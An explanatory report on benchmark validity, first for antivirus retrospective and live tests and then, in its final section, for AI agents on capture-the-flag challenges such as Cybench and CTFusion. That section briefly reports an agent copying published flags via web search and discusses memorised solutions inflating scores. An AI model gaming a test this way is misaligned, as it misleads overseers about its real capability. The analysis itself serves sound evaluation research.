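Virus Bulletin added a test of this kind to its VB100 reviews in February 2009 and called it RAP, for "reactive and proactive". *VB RAP testing* (Hawes, 2009) explains that Virus Bulletin collected malware in four weekly sets, three from the weeks before the product submission deadline and one from the week after. The first three sets measured how quickly vendors reacted to malware they could already have received, and the fourth measured how well their products handled malware that appeared after the deadline.

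Most samples in the earlier sets came from daily collections that laboratories and vendors shared, so a well-connected vendor would have received them at least as early as Virus Bulletin did. For the final week, Hawes claimed only that most samples should be new to vendors. A tester knows when a sample first reached its own laboratory, but a vendor may have received it earlier. Any samples that vendors already had would raise the frozen scores slightly.

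Hawes predicted that detection would decline gently over the three earlier weeks and then drop more sharply, with the largest drop for vendors that relied on reacting quickly rather than on heuristics. Products in the trials generally followed this pattern, but there were many exceptions. Many products did worse on the oldest of the three earlier sets than on the newest, although their makers had had two more weeks to deal with the oldest. Hawes thought sample selection and even national holidays could cause such oddities, and advised readers to wait for several rounds before drawing conclusions.

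The new test made the reviews harder to produce. Virus Bulletin had to wait a week after the submission deadline for the last samples and then check them in a hurry. For the December 2009 review, vendors submitted products by 28 October, but testing could not start until well into November (Virus Bulletin, 2009). RAP results had no effect on the VB100 award.

### The June 2017 results

By 2017 Virus Bulletin was using four five-day sets instead of four weekly ones. Two contained malware found 6–10 days and 1–5 days before testing, and the products scanned these with current updates. The other two contained malware found 1–5 days and 6–10 days after Virus Bulletin froze the products. Grooten (2017), in *VB100 Comparative Review*, published the results for June. These are some of the scores on Windows 7, with days counted from the freeze:

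| Product | WildList | Days −10 to −6 | Days −5 to −1 | Days +1 to +5 | Days +6 to +10 | RAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustPort | 100% | 97.9% | 97.0% | 82.5% | 66.6% | 89.8 |
| Bitdefender | 100% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 73.6% | 51.5% | 82.5 |
| Defenx | 100% | 89.3% | 87.6% | 59.9% | 30.4% | 74.0 |
| MSecure | 100% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 61.8% | 54.8% | 73.9 |
| K7 | 100% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 60.4% | 30.4% | 73.5 |
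| TGSoft (VirIT) | 100% | 36.1% | 46.7% | 30.0% | 25.1% | 36.8 |

The averages for all 30 products with RAP results were 88%, 86%, 65% and 48%, close to what Hawes had predicted eight years earlier. Grooten gave a reason why frozen products still caught so much. Criminals constantly change the small program that first reaches a computer and downloads the rest of the attack, but they change the downloaded malware far less often. So a signature for last month's version may still match this week's.

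Bitdefender and TGSoft both detected the whole WildList. Bitdefender did almost as well on other recent malware, and did worse only on malware that appeared after the freeze. TGSoft missed more than half of the recent malware even with current updates, so its main weakness was detecting malware outside the list, regardless of the malware's age.

TGSoft's apparent improvement from 36.1% to 46.7% is probably not meaningful, because on Windows 10 its scores on the same two sets fell from 45.1% to 30.4%. Clearsight, another small vendor, caught 20% of the first set of new malware on Windows 7 and 45% on Windows 10. Differences that large between two runs of the same product suggest technical problems, so one product's result in one round is weak evidence.

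The RAP score also hides much of the drop, because Virus Bulletin gave equal weight to each of the two older sets and to the average of the two newer ones. If R is the average on the older sets and P the average on the newer ones, the score is (2R + P) / 3. Bitdefender's R of 92.5 and P of 62.5 give a score of (185 + 62.5) / 3, or 82.5, while a plain average of the four sets would be 77.5. Hawes's original formula had given new malware even less weight, since only one of its four weekly sets was newer than the product.

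Two products can have almost the same RAP score but differ widely in how well they detect new malware. MSecure scored 73.9 and Defenx 74.0. Defenx was better on older malware, but MSecure caught 55% of the malware from six to ten days after the freeze, compared with 30% for Defenx. MSecure also failed the VB100 because it raised nine false alarms on Windows 7, while Defenx raised none.

Some rows in the full table are nearly identical. On the newest set, nine of the 30 products scored between 51.4% and 51.9%, including Bitdefender, BullGuard, Emsisoft and eScan. They probably used the same detection engine, since many vendors license one instead of building their own. In 2011, AV-Comparatives had listed eScan as using Bitdefender's engine, and the version numbers in the June 2017 review are also consistent with a shared engine. Bitdefender's updates had numbers such as 7.71954, Emsisoft's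 7.71952 and CompuClever's 7.71953. Defenx and K7 also had closely matching version numbers, and both scored 30.4% on the newest set. The 30 products therefore amounted to far fewer than 30 independent attempts to detect new malware, and the averages partly reflect how many vendors had licensed the same engine.

In the online version of the table, Virus Bulletin gives ESET, Kaspersky and one of Tencent's two products 0.00 in every RAP column, although all three detected the whole WildList. The zeros stand for missing data. In the printed review, Grooten marks all three as "not included in RAP tests". Anyone who averaged the columns of the online table would get 44% for the newest set instead of 48%, and would rank two well-known products last.

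### Other reasons for the drop

When Virus Bulletin froze the products, they stopped receiving updates and lost their internet connection. A connected product can look up an unfamiliar file on its vendor's servers, which may have information that has not yet reached the product in an update. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Procedures* state that the certification tests run with full internet access but that retrospective tests may run offline. Grooten confirms that in June 2017 the products were online for the older malware and offline for the newer malware. The drop at the freeze therefore partly reflects the loss of these lookups.

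In August 2009, AV-Comparatives tested McAfee with and without lookups. McAfee caught 98.7% of the samples with them and 92.6% without them, a difference of about six points. Bitdefender's score fell by nearly 19 points at the freeze in June 2017. If losing lookups lowered Bitdefender's score by as much as McAfee's, more than 12 of those points would still need another explanation. But McAfee's figure comes from malware up to seven months old, and lookups might help more with malware that is only a few days old.

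Bitdefender lost another 22 points between the two newer sets, and the average product lost 17. The products were frozen and offline for both sets, so the missing connection cannot explain this second drop. Either detection became harder as the malware got newer, or the samples from the later days happened to be more difficult.

Sample difficulty varied between rounds. In the February 2018 test, reported in Grooten's *VB100 Comparative Review* (2018), Virus Bulletin used the same method, and Bitdefender scored 94.2%, 93.9%, 89.0% and 87.3%. Freezing and disconnecting it lowered its score by about five points instead of 19. Every product that appeared in both rounds also did better on the newest set in February than in June, with K7 rising from 30% to 75%. Many vendors are unlikely to have improved that much in eight months, so the new malware that winter probably resembled older malware more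 closely.

The round in between supports this explanation. In the December 2017 results from Virus Bulletin (2017), Faronics caught 62% of the newest set, and two months later it caught 85%. A retrospective score therefore depends heavily on which malware appears during the test, and a vendor's score may rise from one round to the next even if its product has not improved. Comparing products within a round is safer, because they are all tested on the same malware.

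The February figures also suggest that the connection mattered more to some products than to others. ALYac, from the Korean vendor ESTsecurity, scored 95.2% and 94.2% on the older sets, then 76.0% and 76.5% on the newer ones. Its score dropped 18 points at the freeze and did not fall further, as one would expect if it depended on online lookups. TGSoft scored between 37% and 43% on all four sets while again detecting the whole WildList, which confirms that the age of the malware did not cause its low scores.

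Both laboratories' tests were also static, so they left out any protection that acts once malware runs. Grooten mentions WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017. Few products had a signature for it on the first day, but many stopped it once it started running.

AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014) shows how much behavioural protection could matter. The laboratory froze 13 products on 7 March, kept them offline, and ran any malware that their scans missed. The products stopped between 57% and 98% of 1,200 new samples, and Bitdefender let through only 20. In 2011, when the laboratory tested scanning alone, Bitdefender, F-Secure and eScan had all scored about 57% with the same basic engine. In 2014 they scored 98%, 88% and 85%. The samples were different, so the rise proves little, but the new gap between the three products suggests that their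 behavioural protection differed much more than their scanners did.

Some of the 2014 scores also depend on the laboratory's decision to give half credit when a product asked the user what to do. eScan blocked 851 samples, asked about 348 and clearly missed only one, so it scored 85%. A user who always clicked "allow" would have been infected 349 times, but a careful eScan user might have been safer than a Bitdefender user.

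### The objection that users update

Vendors objected that nobody should run a product in this state. Customers receive updates every day or every hour, and most are online when they encounter malware. Some vendors said they stayed out of AV-Comparatives' 2010 round because products were tested without an internet connection. In the forum thread *November Restrospective Test Results* (Brandonn2010, 2011), Stefan Kurtzhals, speaking for Avira, wrote that the test was no longer meaningful because so many products relied on online services. A Panda representative accepted that an offline test would lower the company's score, but said its marketing staff would not agree.

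AV-Comparatives replied that frequent updates shorten the delay before a product is updated against new malware but cannot remove it, because the vendor has to obtain the malware, analyse it and send out an update. Anyone who encounters the malware before then depends on what the product can already do.

By 2014 AV-Comparatives was calling the complaint about online services a "marketing excuse". It argued that these services mostly recognise malware the vendor already knows, so they can seldom judge a new file. Some products that relied on them still missed some samples several weeks later, even with the connection restored. Many companies also block such connections on their networks. The laboratory did not publish how many samples the products missed after reconnecting, so readers cannot tell how much difference the connection would have made.

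Both sides are partly right, because they are discussing different uses of the score. As a forecast of how often a customer will be infected, the frozen score is too pessimistic. Virus Bulletin's products had gone up to ten days without an update when the newest samples appeared, whereas a customer's product is usually only hours out of date. Grooten reports that under more realistic conditions, with current updates and an internet connection, products detected on average at least 80% of even the newest malware without running it. That is much higher than the 45% they detected among samples from the tenth day after the freeze, but well below the perfect scores on the WildList.

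The frozen score is a better measure of what a product can do without help from its vendor, because a vendor cannot raise it by quickly adding every sample it receives. AV-Comparatives told readers not to be alarmed by low percentages and to look at its other tests as well. Both AV-Comparatives and AV-TEST also ran live tests, which came closer to a customer's situation because the products kept their updates and internet connection.

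The Panda representative also objected that AV-Comparatives had combined detection scores from offline products with false-alarm figures from the August test, when the products were online. The laboratory's tester replied that the August figures were the right ones because the frozen products were the August versions. The dates did match, but vendors also use their online services to suppress false alarms, so an offline product might have raised more of them than the published figures show. In 2009, however, McAfee had more false alarms online (41) than offline (26), and nobody can correct for the difference without repeating the test.

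Panda had also not received the samples its product missed, though it said other tests provided them as standard practice. By 2014 AV-Comparatives had cut the set to one sample per variant so that vendors could review the results in reasonable time. The smaller set made the scores less precise. For a product that stops 75% of new malware, chance could move the result by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction with 1,200 samples, compared with less than one point with the 9,003 samples used in 2011.

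Vendors' most damaging response was to withdraw from the tests. AV-Comparatives let them stay out of its retrospective test, and Virus Bulletin let them opt out of the offline part of its own. Five vendors stayed out of AV-Comparatives' round in 2010 and eight in 2011, among them McAfee, Symantec, Sophos and Trend Micro. AV-Comparatives suspected that many of the absent products would have done poorly, and its 2010 results give this some support. Of the four vendors that took part that year and dropped out the next, three (Symantec, K7 and PC Tools) had finished in the bottom four of 15. The fourth, Sophos, had finished in the top half, so a bad score was not every vendor's reason. Still, the published 2011 scores probably overstate how well the industry as a whole performed. By 2014 AV-Comparatives ran the test only if enough vendors agreed to take part.

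## Did rolling sample feeds and live tests keep antivirus scores informative?

Rolling sample feeds and live tests have kept antivirus scores only partly informative. Testers now use much newer samples than the WildList supplied, yet the best scores have returned to almost 100%. In AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* of September 2025, 14 of 19 products missed at most two of 9,995 malicious files. Readers can still use the scores to identify a weaker group of products, which had the same members six months later, but not to rank the stronger ones.

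Since the 2000s, some testers had begun to take samples from a continuous feed instead of a monthly list. Some also ran live tests, in which fully updated products visit malicious web addresses that the tester has just found. Live tests addressed the vendors' main objection to testing frozen products.

### A feed shared with vendors

The argument for rolling sample feeds was based on the number of new files. In *Large scale malware collection*, Canto, Dacier and colleagues counted 493,776 distinct malicious files among those VirusTotal received in June 2008, and concluded that any fixed test set would give artificial results.

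In *The Real Time Threat List*, Zwienenberg, Ford and Wegele (2013) presented the Real-Time Threat List (RTTL), a feed hosted by AMTSO and meant to replace the WildList. They built it on a system that the vendor Avira already used to exchange samples, so many vendors could join with little extra work. Testers could also query the RTTL for threats in a particular region.

Any AMTSO member can contribute samples, and so can outsiders such as CERTs, the emergency teams that help countries and organisations respond to attacks. According to AMTSO's *The Real Time Threat List (RTTL)*, a member must upload at least 200 samples a day to get full access to the feed. Security firms outside AMTSO may get limited downloads if the contributors agree.

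By 2025 the feed was receiving about 75,000 submissions a month. The quota of 200 samples a day per member comes to about 6,000 a month, so at most about twelve members can have been meeting it, unless AMTSO applies it loosely. CERTs sent 225 to 800 of the roughly 18,500 samples submitted each week. The feed therefore depends heavily on AMTSO's members, many of them vendors, much as the WildList depended on reporters who worked for vendors.

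Vendors can download a shared feed too, so even fresh samples are not a held-out set. If a tester downloads Tuesday's samples and tests on Thursday, a vendor with access has had the same two days to add signatures. AMTSO reports that nearly 30% of new samples appear in RTTL before they appear anywhere else, so the other 70% or so had already appeared elsewhere. Vendors also received samples from VirusTotal. Canto and colleagues report that it generally sent a vendor any file that its engine had missed and another had flagged, which gave some vendors as many as 10,000 samples a day.

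In *The (testing) world turned upside down* (2017), Harley, who worked for ESET, accepted shared malware collections for certifying products but not for comparing them. Hawes had defended the WildList in much the same way in 2008. Harley noted that the big laboratories collected their own malware for comparative tests.

Under version 1 of the VB100 methodology, Virus Bulletin used an average of 1,200 to 1,300 samples per day from the RTTL feed, but only in the RAP test. To earn the VB100 award, a product still had to detect the entire WildList in three separate passes.

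The quality of the feed may explain this caution. AMTSO considers 90% of RTTL samples malicious, so a product that correctly ignored the rest could have failed a test that allowed no misses. The WildList's samples were older but more reliable. In version 1.2, Virus Bulletin replaced RAP with a "diversity test" but still fetched the latest WildList before each round. The current pass mark is 75%, so a product can ignore some unsuitable samples and still pass.

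### The end of the WildList and ThreatList

The WildList continued after most of its defenders had stopped supporting it, until Verizon, which owned ICSA Labs, ended it. AMTSO said this left a gap in the industry, and its *ThreatList License Agreement* (2023) set out the terms for a successor.

ThreatList combined features of the WildList and RTTL. AMTSO invited the former WildList reporters to take part and asked contributors to send only their most prevalent samples and previously unknown threats, without personal data. Participation was free, and participants elected a volunteer board that decided who could report. Testers who did not report needed the board's approval to get samples. ThreatList used RTTL's infrastructure, but AMTSO kept the two separate.

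AMTSO halted ThreatList after trials and outreach in 2024 and 2025. Its notice gives no reason beyond a plan to move the key features into RTTL. Running two systems that needed samples from many of the same companies may have been too much for volunteers. The WildList had already struggled to find active reporters, and ThreatList contributors were asked to choose their samples carefully when they could upload to RTTL in bulk.

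### A live test, case by case

AV-Comparatives' web crawler might find a page offering a free game that is really a Trojan. The laboratory prepares identical Windows computers, each with one antivirus product on its default settings. It installs every product's latest updates before the test case begins, and logs whether each product can reach its vendor's online service.

AV-Comparatives then sends the address to all the machines at once. A vendor may learn of the page at any moment, so a product tested an hour later would have an advantage. The laboratory also checks whether servers give different visitors different files.

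One product may block the page and another the download. If a product blocks neither, the game runs, and the laboratory waits several minutes so that the malware can act and the product can stop it or undo the damage. The laboratory's own software monitors files, Windows settings, running programs and network traffic, so the verdict does not depend on what the product reports. If the malware is not running and the system is unchanged, the product has protected the computer. If the malware has changed the system and the product has neither prompted the user nor repaired the damage, the computer counts as compromised. The laboratory then resets the machine for the next address.

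To test for false alarms, AV-Comparatives visits about a thousand popular websites and installs about a hundred widely downloaded programs. The British laboratory SE Labs chooses its threats differently, combining live internet threats with targeted attacks that use well-established techniques, according to its statement in AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026).

### What fresh samples cost

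A live test yields few usable cases. AV-Comparatives says in its *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) that it checks several tens of thousands of malicious addresses a year, but it based its results for those two months on only 200. It discards duplicates, harmless files, sites that disappear during the test, and attacks that do not work on a fully patched computer. At 200 cases every two months, it must discard more than nine addresses in ten. Removing sites that vanish quickly is unavoidable, but it probably raises the products' scores, because vendors have more time to notice a site that stays online.

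A perfect score is also weaker evidence when the test set is small. A product that misses 1.5% of threats would have about a 5% chance of blocking all 200 samples in a test, since 0.985^200 is about 0.05. AV-Comparatives warns that a 100% score means only that the product blocked all the samples in that test.

Automatic feeds make it easier to gather files in large numbers, but the files are less reliable. Of 4,119 samples that Canto and colleagues collected from decoy computers, 1,045 were corrupted, mostly by interrupted downloads. Most antivirus products flagged the corrupted files anyway.

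Virus Bulletin checked RTTL samples by scanning them with several antivirus engines, then examined by hand those on which the engines disagreed or gave no clear result. This is quick, but the newest malware needs more manual checking because few engines recognise it yet, and engines may still copy each other's mistakes. Running the samples avoids that risk but takes longer. According to its test plan, the Polish laboratory AVLab (2026) downloads new samples several times a day and runs each one for nine minutes on an unprotected machine before adding it to the test.

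AVLab removes duplicates by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single byte changes the hash, so this method cannot recognise a repackaged copy. When AV-Comparatives introduced its Malware Protection Test, it was receiving up to 300,000 new samples a day, most of which were variants of the same malware or did not work on current Windows.

It therefore clusters related variants so that no piece of malware dominates the set. If 400 of 1,000 samples were versions of one Trojan, a single good signature could raise a product's score by 40 percentage points. Clustering prevents this but makes the score a poorer estimate of how often customers get infected, because a widespread Trojan may count no more than a rarer one.

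Even careful checking leaves some questionable samples. AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* describes a round with about 38,000 files and 21 vendors. Nine vendors gave feedback, disputing 38 files. The laboratory accepted 25 of the objections, none of which changed an award. That error rate is very low, about seven in 10,000, but several of today's leading products differ by only one or two files. Vendors also review only the samples they missed, so nobody has much reason to report an unsuitable file that every product flagged.

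AMTSO's testing standard covers how a laboratory conducts and documents a test. The laboratory files a plan, vendors may comment on it, and an assessor later checks whether the laboratory complied. For Virus Bulletin's December 2023 tests, AMTSO (2024) recorded that three vendors commented beforehand without raising concerns about the scope or method, and that two others had dropped out of the round. The standard is still in use, as AMTSO's *SE Labs Q3 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) shows. It makes it harder for a laboratory to change the rules after seeing the results, but a test can comply fully and still be too easy. Harley warned that AMTSO membership does not certify or endorse a laboratory's tests.

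### What scores near 100% mean

The Malware Protection Test uses files, which may already be on the disk or arrive on a USB stick. Products first scan them offline and online, and the laboratory then runs whatever the scans missed. In September 2025, protection rates ranged from 99.48% to 100%. In AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), which covers the March round, 20 products scored between 99.09% and 99.98% on 10,000 samples. Counting missed files makes the differences easier to see:

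| Product | Missed, Sept 2025 | Missed, March 2026 | False alarms, Sept | False alarms, March | Offline detection, March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESET | 0 | 7 | 10 | 16 | 96.4% |
| Microsoft | 0 | 7 | 27 | 3 | 89.2% |
| McAfee | 0 | 3 | 46 | 14 | 86.1% |
| Kaspersky | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 92.1% |
| Bitdefender | 1 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 97.6% |
| F-Secure | 1 | 2 | 45 | 19 | 98.6% |
| K7 | 10 | 41 | 8 | 24 | 95.1% |
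| Panda | 15 | 83 | 85 | 54 | 56.1% |
| Trend Micro | 48 | 91 | 6 | 8 | 85.6% |
| Quick Heal | 52 | 50 | 23 | 16 | 70.4% |

In March, F-Secure scored 99.98% and Quick Heal 99.50%. The scores differ by less than half a percentage point, but Quick Heal missed 50 malicious files and F-Secure missed two. Chance could easily explain a difference between two misses and none, but is unlikely to explain one this large.

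The order at the top changed between the rounds. ESET and Microsoft shared first place in September but eleventh in March. The division between stronger and weaker products was much more stable. The five products outside the top group in September (K7, Malwarebytes, Panda, Trend Micro and Quick Heal) were outside it again in March, although Panda had entered a different edition. The 13 products from September's top group that took part again all stayed in it. A buyer can therefore learn something from a product's group, but very little from its exact rank.

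AV-Comparatives already presents the results in this way. It groups similar scores using hierarchical clustering, and the testers adjust the groups when the result would not make sense. Many products tie simply because they share a detection engine. In March the 14 products in the top group used only seven main engines, because G Data, Total Defense and VIPRE use Bitdefender's, F-Secure, Fortect and TotalAV use Avira's, and AVG and Norton use Avast's.

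Comparing the two rounds' percentages is less reliable. Of the 18 products that appeared in both, 17 missed more files in March, which suggests that the samples were harder. AV-Comparatives had also changed its selection rule. From 2026 it tests slightly more than 10,000 files, then removes the oldest files that every product detected until 10,000 remain. This lowers the percentages a little but cannot increase the number of misses. For example, a product that missed 91 of 10,500 files would score 99.13%, or 99.09% after 500 files that every product detected were removed.

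Because the leading products miss so few malicious files, false alarms decide many of the awards. A product in the top group gets the highest award only if it raises no more than ten false alarms. In September, six of the 14 leading products lost that award solely because of false alarms, while ESET and G Data kept it with exactly ten each. Microsoft missed no malicious files but raised 27 false alarms, and it received the same award as Trend Micro, which missed 48 files and raised six false alarms. Someone who fears infection more than interruptions might well prefer Microsoft, so AV-Comparatives is right to publish the raw figures as well.

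The offline scores separate products much more clearly, ranging from 56.1% to 98.6% in March. Among the products in both rounds, the eight with the lowest offline scores came in the same order each time. But a product scores lower offline if it keeps some of its detection on the vendor's servers, a design that can make it harder for criminals to adapt to new rules. Panda's detection rate rose from 56% offline to 88% online, and its protection rate was 99.17% after testers ran the malware it had missed. The offline score is most useful to people who often work without a connection.

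The high protection rates partly reflect how AV-Comparatives selected its samples. For both rounds, it stopped collecting samples about a month before testing, so vendors had at least four weeks to deal with every file. It also chose malware common among users, which vendors are especially likely to have seen. In an earlier round, it said that high rates were "to be expected" because it used current, relevant malware and left out exotic samples.

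The live test suggests that newer threats are harder to stop. In the forum thread *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), a user quotes scores of 99% for Microsoft and 98.5% for ESET on 400 cases. That would be four misses for Microsoft and six for ESET, whereas each product missed only seven of 10,000 files in March. Their failure rates were roughly 14 and 21 times as high in the live test, even though it gave them an extra chance to block the web page. The figures are second-hand and the two tests use different kinds of cases, but even four misses in 400 would be very unlikely at the March rate.

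According to the same thread, AV-Comparatives put Microsoft in the first group and ESET in the second. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft but not ESET among the seven winners of the highest award. A difference of two misses is weak evidence that one product is better. If two equally good products differed on only two cases, both cases would favour the same product half the time. Grouping close scores does not remove this uncertainty for products near the boundary between groups.

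Other live tests are saturated too. AVLab's *Recent Results in September 2025* (2025) gives an average blocking rate of 100% for 15 products on 401 samples. In AVLab's *Recent Results in March 2026* (2026), the top certificate requires 99.6%, so a product could miss one of the 421 samples and still pass, but not two.

Vendors may also be tuning their products to the tests again, and the published scores could not rule that out. New samples do little to stop vendors from preparing for the kind of test they will face, because AV-Comparatives is known to prefer common malware and use default settings. The two rounds agree, which suggests that the gaps between groups are real, but a vendor that tuned successfully in September could have done so again in March.

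Counting false alarms catches the crudest form of tuning, in which a product flags almost anything unfamiliar. But vendors can prepare for this check too, because they can easily add popular websites and programs to a list of safe items. One user in the forum thread reported more false alarms from Microsoft Defender since the review that gave it none than in the previous six months. That user's experience proves little about Defender, but a test that installs about a hundred popular programs could easily miss false alarms on newly released or obscure software.

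## Do capture-the-flag scores overstate what AI agents can do?

Scores on old capture-the-flag challenges probably overstate how well AI agents would do on new ones, but nobody has established by how much. In the most direct comparison, agents solved an average of 14.4% of challenges from 2017 to 2023 and 6.3% of challenges in contests that were still running. The gap could exist because the agents remembered solutions to the older challenges or because the newer contests were harder. Looking up an answer is easier to prove than remembering one because the lookup appears in the agent's logs. When researchers gave one agent a web search tool, it copied a published flag in 63 cases that they found.

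### Two collections of old challenges

Much of this evidence comes from two public benchmarks that reuse challenges from contests for human hackers. NYU CTF Bench (2024), from researchers at New York University, contains 200 challenges from the 2017 to 2023 editions of CSAW, a university-level contest. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) at Stanford assembled Cybench from 40 tasks used in four professional-level contests between 2022 and 2024.

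Zhang and colleagues chose recent tasks for Cybench so that models would be less likely to have trained on the solutions. Nearly half of the tasks came out after December 2023, the training cutoff of seven of the eight models they tested. For those seven models, these tasks worked like a retrospective antivirus test. This safeguard doesn't apply to newer models with later cutoffs, which could have trained on write-ups of all 40 tasks.

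Zhang and colleagues graded the difficulty of each Cybench task by how long the first human team took to solve it in the contest, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, the models of 2024 solved no task that had taken people longer than 11 minutes. The highest score Stanford AIMS Lab lists for these models is 0.257, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That score includes partial credit for intermediate steps, so it is not comparable with later solve rates. Cybench seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement, and Zhang and colleagues expected it to remain relevant "for years to come", partly because they could add new tasks.

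### Cybench reaches its ceiling

Anthropic's models reached the top of Cybench in about a year and a half. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, scored two of the older ones. The later figures come from system cards, the documents in which AI companies report their tests of a new model. Anthropic (2026) published one in February for Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published another in April for Claude Mythos Preview. All the scores are pass@1:

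| Model | Zhuo and colleagues, 40 tasks | February card, 37 tasks | April card, 35 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 60% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 79% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | – | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | – | 100% |

In February Anthropic called the benchmark saturated. In April it judged that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about the best models.

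The same models scored higher in April because Anthropic had found that its grader was marking some correct answers as wrong. Anthropic had also dropped a few tasks, but that explains only part of the rise. Removing two tasks that Opus 4.5 always failed would have raised its score from 79% to only about 84%, and it rose to 89%. The earlier scores therefore understated what the models could do, even though the tasks were old and public.

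The test set-up also affects scores. Zhuo and colleagues stopped each attempt after 40 turns, so some of the jump from 30% to 60% may come from Anthropic's more generous conditions. Milner and colleagues ran six strong models from 2026 on Cybench with a $3 spending cap, and the median model recovered a flag in only 36% of its runs. One of the six was Claude Opus 4.8, a successor to the model that had scored 100% in Anthropic's own tests. Opus 4.8 may have done much better than the median, but the gap between 36% and 100% suggests that budget and tools can matter as much as the choice of model.

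Solutions to the Cybench tasks were available online by 2026, so some of the perfect score may come from memorization. Results on private tasks suggest that most of it does not. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview a simulated attack on a company network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. Mythos Preview was the first frontier model to complete it, and it could not have had access to a solution beforehand.

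That does not show how much memory contributed to any single step in the table. Each of the 37 tasks is worth 2.7 percentage points, so Opus 4.6's original 14-point lead over Opus 4.5 amounts to about five tasks, and a handful of remembered write-ups could have produced it.

### The same agents on old and live challenges

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) compared old challenges directly with new ones. They entered AI agents in five online contests in July and August 2025: CubeCTF, UIUCTF, WWCTF, SekaiCTF and ScriptCTF. The organisers had not released the challenges before, so the models could not have trained on them, and there were no write-ups to find.

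Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in two agent programs. EnIGMA gives a model interactive tools such as a debugger, while D-CIPHER divides the work between a planner and several executors. Each of the six combinations had up to three attempts at a challenge, with about $3 of model use per attempt, and one success counted as a solve. For the old challenges, Lee and colleagues used 180 from NYU CTF Bench, after excluding four they needed for development and others with faults such as missing files.

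If six agents enter a contest as separate teams, they distort the public scoreboard. If they share one account, the contest website marks a challenge as solved for all six as soon as one agent solves it, and the others can no longer try it.

Lee and colleagues used one account and placed a program called a proxy between the agents and the website. Suppose agent A is the first to find a flag. The proxy submits it to the website, which credits the team, and the proxy saves the correct answer. The challenge still appears unsolved to agent B. When B submits a flag later, the proxy checks it against the saved answer and reports the result only to B. The contest records one solve for the team, but the researchers get a separate result for each agent.

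Every combination did at least twice as well on the old challenges:

| Model | Agent | Live contests | Old challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 6.8% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| Average | | 6.3% | 14.4% |

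The three models finished in the same order on the old and live challenges, with GPT-4.1 first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet last. Lee and colleagues conclude that old challenges inflate the scores but leave the ranking of models stable. The evidence for a stable ranking is weak. The live percentages fit a total of 176 challenges, which would mean that GPT-4.1 had 26 solves across its two agents, Gemini 22 and Claude 18. Chance could easily produce differences that small, and even random live results would put three models in the same order one time in six. The order of the six model-agent pairings did change, with GPT-4.1 and D-CIPHER third on the old challenges and tied for last on the live ones.

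### Harder contests or remembered solutions?

To check whether the live contests were simply harder, Lee and colleagues used ratings from CTFtime, a website that tracks contests and gives each one a weight based on participation, results and user votes. The old contests had an average weight of 31.6 and the live ones 39.6, so the live ones were somewhat harder by this measure.

The five contests in that average differed widely. UIUCTF had a weight of 69.4 and SekaiCTF 55.0, while the other three were all below 25. At SekaiCTF, five of the six combinations were unranked, apparently because they solved none of its 37 challenges. Without that contest, the live average would be at most 7.8%, still only slightly more than half the score on the old challenges, so its difficulty cannot explain the whole gap.

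Still, a contest's weight is only a rough guide to how hard its challenges are for an AI agent. In tests by Zhuo and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 25% of the tasks in Cybench but only 16.7% of those in NYU CTF Bench, even though Cybench draws on professional contests and NYU CTF Bench on a university one. The weights could therefore leave out differences in difficulty that are large enough to matter.

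The models could have learned the old solutions in training. The newest challenges in NYU CTF Bench date from 2023, and all three models had later knowledge cutoffs: April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 for GPT-4.1 and early 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. To test whether the models were using such knowledge, Lee and colleagues repeated the D-CIPHER runs with an added instruction not to use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the challenge and to rely only on the agent's own reasoning. They could no longer run Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had withdrawn. The other two models together solved 35 out of 360, down from 49 without the instruction.

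This is weak evidence of memory. The overall success rate was 84/720, or 11.7%. If the 720 results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 2.4 percentage points. The difference was 3.9 points (z ≈ 1.6), and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in ten.

Both versions of the agent faced the same challenges, so their results were not independent. A better test would count only the challenges where the outcome changed, but that number can't be worked out from the totals of 49 and 35 solves. If the agent lost 14 solves with the instruction and gained none, z would be 14/√14, or 3.7, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If it lost 40 and gained 26, z would be 14/√66, or 1.7, almost as weak as before.

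Even a clear drop in scores would be hard to interpret. Nearly everything a language model knows about hacking comes from its training, so an instruction to ignore that knowledge might suppress ordinary skill as well as remembered answers. Giving the same instruction to agents in a live contest, where they have no solutions to remember, would help show whether this happens. If scores fell there too, the instruction would be harming general performance.

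The absolute scores probably understate what the models can do. Of 2,866 failed attempts on the old challenges, 45% ended when the agent reached the spending cap. Another 30% hung, for example because the agent had opened a text editor that never returned control. With a higher cap and more reliable software, the same models would probably have solved more challenges, both old and new. A score on old challenges can therefore overstate how well an agent would do on new ones and still understate what a well-funded attacker could do with the model.

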